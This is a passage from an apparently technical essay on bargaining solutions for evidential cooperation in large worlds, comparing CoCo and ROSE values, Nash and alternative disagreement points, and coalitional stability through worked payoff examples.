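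If the players in Example 60 could transfer utility one for one, the CoCo fallback would be (−3, 2), which totals −1. The largest possible total is 8, so each player gains half of the difference, 4.5, and the result is (1.5, 6.5). Now suppose you acquire an option that you don't care about but that another player would pay $1,000 to avoid. As Diffractor points out, the CoCo value lets you demand $500 for not using it. Players therefore have an incentive to invent worse ways to hurt one another, even if they never use them.

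Diffractor's first remedy is to use a Nash equilibrium as the fallback, or preferably a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the players' fallback actions. Each player then chooses its fallback because it is the best response if talks fail, rather than because the other player hates it. Diffractor mainly worries that a game can have many correlated equilibria and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two players. Under additive separability, the first problem arises only when there are ties, and the remedy gives the Nash default.

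A commenter objects that a Nash equilibrium fallback gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. Suppose player 2 comes to value its hostile action at 3.1 instead of 2. It now prefers that action to its old selfish one, so the hostile action becomes its Nash default and d becomes (−3, 3.1). Without payments, the NBS is then (2, 5), which is even worse for player 1 than the outcome under threats. Player 2 also gets 5 by its old preferences, since the compromise does not use the hostile action.

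The commenter does not consider this a very strong argument, because the CoCo value may also give agents reasons to modify or misreport their preferences. In ECL, distant agents would have to be able to predict the change. It would also be risky, since player 2 would actually want to do harm if cooperation failed.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for random-order surplus extraction), is also easiest to define for two players who can pay each other. Suppose player 1 moves first:

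1. Player 1 commits to an action and pays player 2 to respond in the way that maximizes their total payoff. The payment leaves player 2 with exactly what it could get by responding in its own interest.
2. Player 1 chooses the action that leaves it with the most after this payment. Call that amount E₁.
3. Player 2 then proposes that they both take the actions with the largest possible total, T. It gives player 1 the amount E₁ and keeps the rest.

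The ROSE value averages this result with the one for the opposite order, so player 1 gets T/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2. In each order, the fallback is what the second player would do for its own benefit, not what would hurt the first player most. A costless button that destroys the other player's payoff has no effect, because it lowers the total and the other player's own best payoff by the same amount.

In Example 60 with payments, player 1 would serve itself and pay player 2 to help. The total is 7, and player 2 could have had 3 by serving itself, so E₁ is 4. E₂ is also 4, so the ROSE value is (4, 4), the same as it would be without the hostile action. The preference change would also gain player 2 very little. If player 2 valued the hostile action at 3.1, the ROSE value would be (3.9, 4.1), while an even split from the Nash default would give (0.95, 7.05).

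The ROSE value remains vulnerable to some threats. If an option would earn its owner $10 and cost someone else $100, the owner can collect $10 for not using it. Conditional threats are harder to deal with because they are hard to distinguish from conditional offers of help.

ECL agents cannot pay each other, so they would need a more general version of the ROSE value. This version starts with a point on the frontier, weights the utilities so that this point has the largest weighted sum, and treats weighted utility as money. The point is a solution if the ROSE value calculated this way gives each player the same payoff as the point does. For Example 60, the same procedure with the CoCo value gives the threat outcome of (2.5, 4.75), while the ROSE value gives three solutions, (3, 4.5), (4, 4) and (4.5, 3). All three give each player at least its Nash equilibrium payoff of 3, but agents who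 cannot communicate would still have to choose the same one.

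## Third answer: some agents cooperate and leave others out

Under both the Nash default and the threat point, everyone falls back on their default actions if one agent refuses the compromise. Treutlein points out that ECL need not work this way, because any group of agents can settle on a compromise of its own and ignore the rest. If a third agent drops out, Alice and Bob can still help each other.

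Such groups can also form without any intent to exclude. In the Center on Long-Term Risk post on cooperation heuristics, Gloor expects value systems to form somewhat overlapping clusters around shared priorities. Gloor also recommends cooperating mostly with value systems we know well. Adding participants does not automatically increase the gains, since each one takes a share of everyone's attention, and agents are better at helping values they understand. Civilizations with alien values would then probably cooperate mostly among themselves too.

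### Coalitions and the core

A coalition is a subset of the agents who compromise among themselves and ignore the rest. It blocks an outcome if all its members could do better by splitting off. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks, and economists call these outcomes coalitionally stable. The full set of agents also counts as a coalition, so no feasible alternative to a core outcome is better for every agent.

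Treutlein wants an ECL compromise to be stable because agents would plausibly leave for a smaller group that offered them more. Stability also gives some protection against free riders, because the others can exclude an agent that takes a lot from the compromise and contributes little.

The payoffs a coalition can secure depend on how outsiders respond. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes two common assumptions. For the α-core, a coalition splits off only if its members gain no matter what the outsiders do, even if the outsiders try to hurt them. For the γ-core, the coalition expects each outsider to act alone. Under additive separability, this assumption leads to what Treutlein calls the Nash equilibrium core. The α-core is larger because coalitions that expect the worst have fewer reasons to split off.

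### Two players who do better without a third

In Treutlein's Example 66, players 1 and 2 each have three options. The table lists what each option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |

Player 3 can produce 5 for itself or nothing for anyone. In the Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose option 1 and the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). Treutlein suggests thinking of option 2 as a goal that players 1 and 2 share. If both pursue it, they get 8 each, but player 3 no longer benefits from their separate projects and gets only 5.

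No stable outcome gives all three players at least their equilibrium payoffs. To see this, take three times the combined payoff of players 1 and 2 and add player 3's payoff. By this measure option 1 contributes 20 and options 2 and 3 contribute 24 each, while player 3 adds at most 5. Every feasible outcome therefore satisfies

3(x₁ + x₂) + x₃ ≤ 53.

If player 3 gets at least 15, players 1 and 2 get at most 12⅔ between them. If neither of them gets less than 5, neither can get more than 7⅔. Both would then rather split off and get 8 each, and player 3 can't discourage them, because nothing it does affects their payoffs.

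(Treutlein's own proof assumes that a stable outcome must give players 1 and 2 at least 8 each. By the definition of the core, 8 for one of them is enough to stop them from leaving together for (8, 8). The inequality above shows that the conclusion holds anyway.)

This is Treutlein's main argument against the Nash default. Player 3 gets 10 of its 15 units only because players 1 and 2 don't cooperate with each other. If player 3 refused to take part, players 1 and 2 would still have good reason to choose option 2. The default therefore doesn't describe what player 3 would get by refusing, though it may well describe a world without ECL.

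### A default based on what each agent can secure alone

Treutlein's alternative gives each agent the payoff it can be sure of without help, provided that nobody makes threats. For agent j, we can calculate it as follows:

1. Take another agent i and consider every coalition that i might belong to, including i alone.
2. For each coalition, consider the compromises that are Pareto optimal for its members. This rules out threats, since the members act only for their own benefit, but they may still harm j as a side effect.
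3. Find the least that i would contribute to j under any of these compromises. Call this Aᵢⱼ.
4. Add up these worst cases over all other agents, and add the most that j can produce for itself. The total is dⱼ.

In Example 66, the worst case for player 3 is that players 1 and 2 choose option 2 and contribute nothing to player 3, so d₃ = 5. The worst case for player 1 is that player 2 serves only itself, which leaves player 1 with the 5 it can produce alone. The same is true of player 2, so the alternative default is (5, 5, 5).

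Theorem 65 states that, under additive separability, the core is never empty if coalitions expect these worst-case contributions from outsiders. The proof uses a 1967 result by the economist Herbert Scarf. Three players are enough to show the proof's main idea. Suppose each of the three pairs could secure the payoffs in some list x for its members. Together, the three players can then achieve at least x if each divides its resources equally between what it would do in its two pairs. Player 1 gets half of what it would receive in each of its pairs. Players 2 and 3 use the other half of their resources to act as a pair of their own, and they still contribute at least the worst case that player 1 had allowed for. Player 1 therefore gets at least x₁ in total, and the same holds for the other two. By Scarf's result, the core is nonempty if the whole group can always match its coalitions in this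 way.

The argument fails if coalitions expect Nash equilibrium contributions from outsiders. In Example 66, player 3 would then count on 5 units from player 1, but when player 1 pairs up with player 2, it contributes nothing to player 3. The Nash equilibrium core is therefore empty in this example.

### How the defaults change the outcome

Treutlein does not work out the NBS for Example 66, but it follows from the payoffs above. Players 1 and 2 are in the same position, so they get the same payoff x. The relevant stretch of the frontier runs from (6, 6, 17) to (8, 8, 5), where player 3 gets 53 − 6x. With 5 as the default payoff of players 1 and 2, the NBS maximizes

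(x − 5)² · (53 − 6x − d₃).

If d₃ = 5, the maximum is at x = 7. If d₃ = 15, the formula peaks at about 5.89, which lies outside this stretch, so the solution is the corner at x = 6.

| Default | Outcome | Players 1 and 2 choose |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: (5, 5, 15) | (6, 6, 17) | option 3 |
| Alternative: (5, 5, 5) | (7, 7, 11) | options 2 and 3 equally often |
| Two-player coalition: (8, 8, 5) | (8, 8, 5) | option 2 |

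Player 3 produces 5 for itself in every case. The last default is already Pareto optimal, so it leaves no further joint gain.

The outcome (7, 7, 11) is also harder to coordinate on. It lies on a straight stretch of the frontier, so options 2 and 3 are tied under the common weights. Players 1 and 2 can reach it if each randomizes evenly between the two options, or if one chooses option 2 and the other option 3. But if both choose option 2, the outcome is (8, 8, 5), and if both choose option 3, it is (6, 6, 17).

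### The alternative does not guarantee stability

Treutlein writes that the alternative disagreement point "guarantees stability", but Example 66 is a counterexample. Players 1 and 2 get 7 each under the Nash bargaining solution with that disagreement point, and they would still leave to get 8 each.

Treutlein's Example 64 is another counterexample. The contributions are as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
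|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The Nash equilibrium and the threat point are both (3, 3, 3). The NBS is about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), with players 1 and 2 choosing option 3 two thirds of the time and option 2 otherwise. Player 3 gains most from this compromise and does nothing for the others. Treutlein uses this example to show that the NBS can be unstable, since players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. He adds that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. The alternative default is also (3, 3, 3), because in the worst case the other two players each serve only themselves, so it leads to the same unstable outcome.

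Treutlein identifies a stable outcome in this game, (5, 5, 3), but no stable outcome gives player 3 more than 3. If player 1 switches from option 2 to option 3, player 3 gains 2 units and players 1 and 2 lose half a unit each. Player 3 could make up their loss exactly, but only by giving up 3 units of its own. A compromise in this game can therefore be stable or benefit all three players, but not both.

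The alternative default d does have the weaker property that some outcome in the core gives every agent j at least dⱼ. Each agent can secure its own dⱼ alone, so every outcome in the core gives it at least that much, and Theorem 65 ensures that the core is not empty. But the NBS measured from d may lie outside the core, because d reflects only what agents can secure alone and not what they can secure in groups. Treutlein correctly observes that the NBS would be stable if d itself were in the core. However, no outcome in the core can be improved for everyone, so a default in the core, such as (8, 8, 5), already settles most of what the bargaining was supposed to decide. Treutlein seems not to have corrected the stronger claim, since EconPapers, an index of economics papers, lists no revision by him after August 2023.

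The alternative default also cannot describe what agents would do without ECL, although we can still calculate the NBS from it. In Example 66, players 1 and 2 can end up with 5 each only if both choose option 1, which gives player 3 at least 10, so no combination of actions produces (5, 5, 5). Treutlein's model, however, assumes that the disagreement point is feasible. Each number is a guarantee based on a different worst case, and these worst cases cannot all happen together.

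### Treating coalitions as constraints

Another approach keeps the default but restricts the outcomes. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, choose the core outcome with the largest product of payoffs. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, derive a similar rule from axioms. Both rules maximize the same product of gains as the NBS, but only over the outcomes that no coalition blocks. A coalition's payoff from leaving affects the result only when it rules out an outcome that the agents would otherwise have chosen.

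By construction, this rule never picks an unstable outcome. Its weakness for ECL is that it can pick several outcomes. Take Example 66 with (5, 5, 5) as the individual disagreement payoffs and Treutlein's worst-case assumption about outsiders. If player 2 always chooses option 2 and player 1 chooses option 1 with probability t and option 2 otherwise, the payoffs are

(8 + t, 8 − 4t, 5 + 5t).

These outcomes are stable as long as player 2 gets at least 5, because players 1 and 2 cannot both do better by leaving. The product of gains is largest at t ≈ 0.40, which gives about (8.40, 6.42, 6.98). Swapping players 1 and 2 gives an equally good solution, (6.42, 8.40, 6.98).

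Agents who can talk could toss a coin to choose between the two, but in ECL each has to guess. If players 1 and 2 each aim for the solution that favours them, they get about 6.81 each, less than the 8 they could have had by ignoring player 3. In Example 64, the rule does not narrow down the core, because player 3 gains nothing in any stable outcome and so the product is always zero.

### Can the excluded agent still cooperate?

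Finnveden describes a similar conflict in a game with money. Three agents, i, j and k, each have a button:

- i's button costs i and k $1 each and gives j $3;
- j's button costs j and k $1 each and gives i $3;
- k's button costs k $1 and gives i and j $1 each.

Agents i, j and k can also transfer money to one another. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets $0. If only i and j press their buttons, they get $2 each and k loses $2. If all three press, i and j get $3 each and k loses $3, which totals $3 before transfers. Agents i and j would each need at least $2 to prefer this to their own deal, and k would need at least $0 to prefer it to no cooperation, so the three would need at least $4 but have only $3 to divide.

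Because money is transferable, the NBS splits the gain over the default equally. If the default is that nobody cooperates, the outcome is ($1, $1, $1), but i and j would abandon this for a deal that gives them $2 each. If the default is that deal, ($2, $2, −$2), the three agents have only $1 more to share, and the outcome is about ($2.33, $2.33, −$1.67). Treutlein's alternative default would be ($0, $0, −$2), since i and j can each be sure only of what they get alone, while k has to allow for their deal. The outcome is then about ($1.67, $1.67, −$0.33), which i and j would also abandon.

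Finnveden expects i and j to leave k out. Agent i can argue that if it cooperates with j in a way that leaves k worse off, j will probably do the same, which is all i needs. Finnveden acknowledges that this might change in a richer setting where treating others fairly is important. The argument also depends on i's decision to exclude k being good evidence about j's decision. If i and j correlate mainly through a general policy of helping everyone who reasons alike, excluding k might weaken i's evidence that j will cooperate.

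Agent k may still have a reason to press its button. Finnveden imagines k reasoning that i and j will cooperate whatever k does, but that helping them is evidence that they will send k money. With that money, k might lose $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden is unsure whether this belief is reasonable. In an ordinary ECL argument, k would believe that if it refuses, the others will probably refuse too, but k would be very glad if they did.

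The beliefs needed for a three-way deal are at least consistent. Suppose all three agents are almost certain of the deal that costs k $1.67, give a small probability to the deal between i and j alone, and give a far smaller one to no cooperation. If k refuses, by far the most likely explanation is that i and j have kept to their own deal, so k expects to lose $2 and does better by helping. If i refuses to press its button, neither deal can be in force, so i expects $0 instead of $2.33. The same is true for j. With these beliefs, k accepts a loss compared with a world without ECL because it does not expect refusing to bring about that world.
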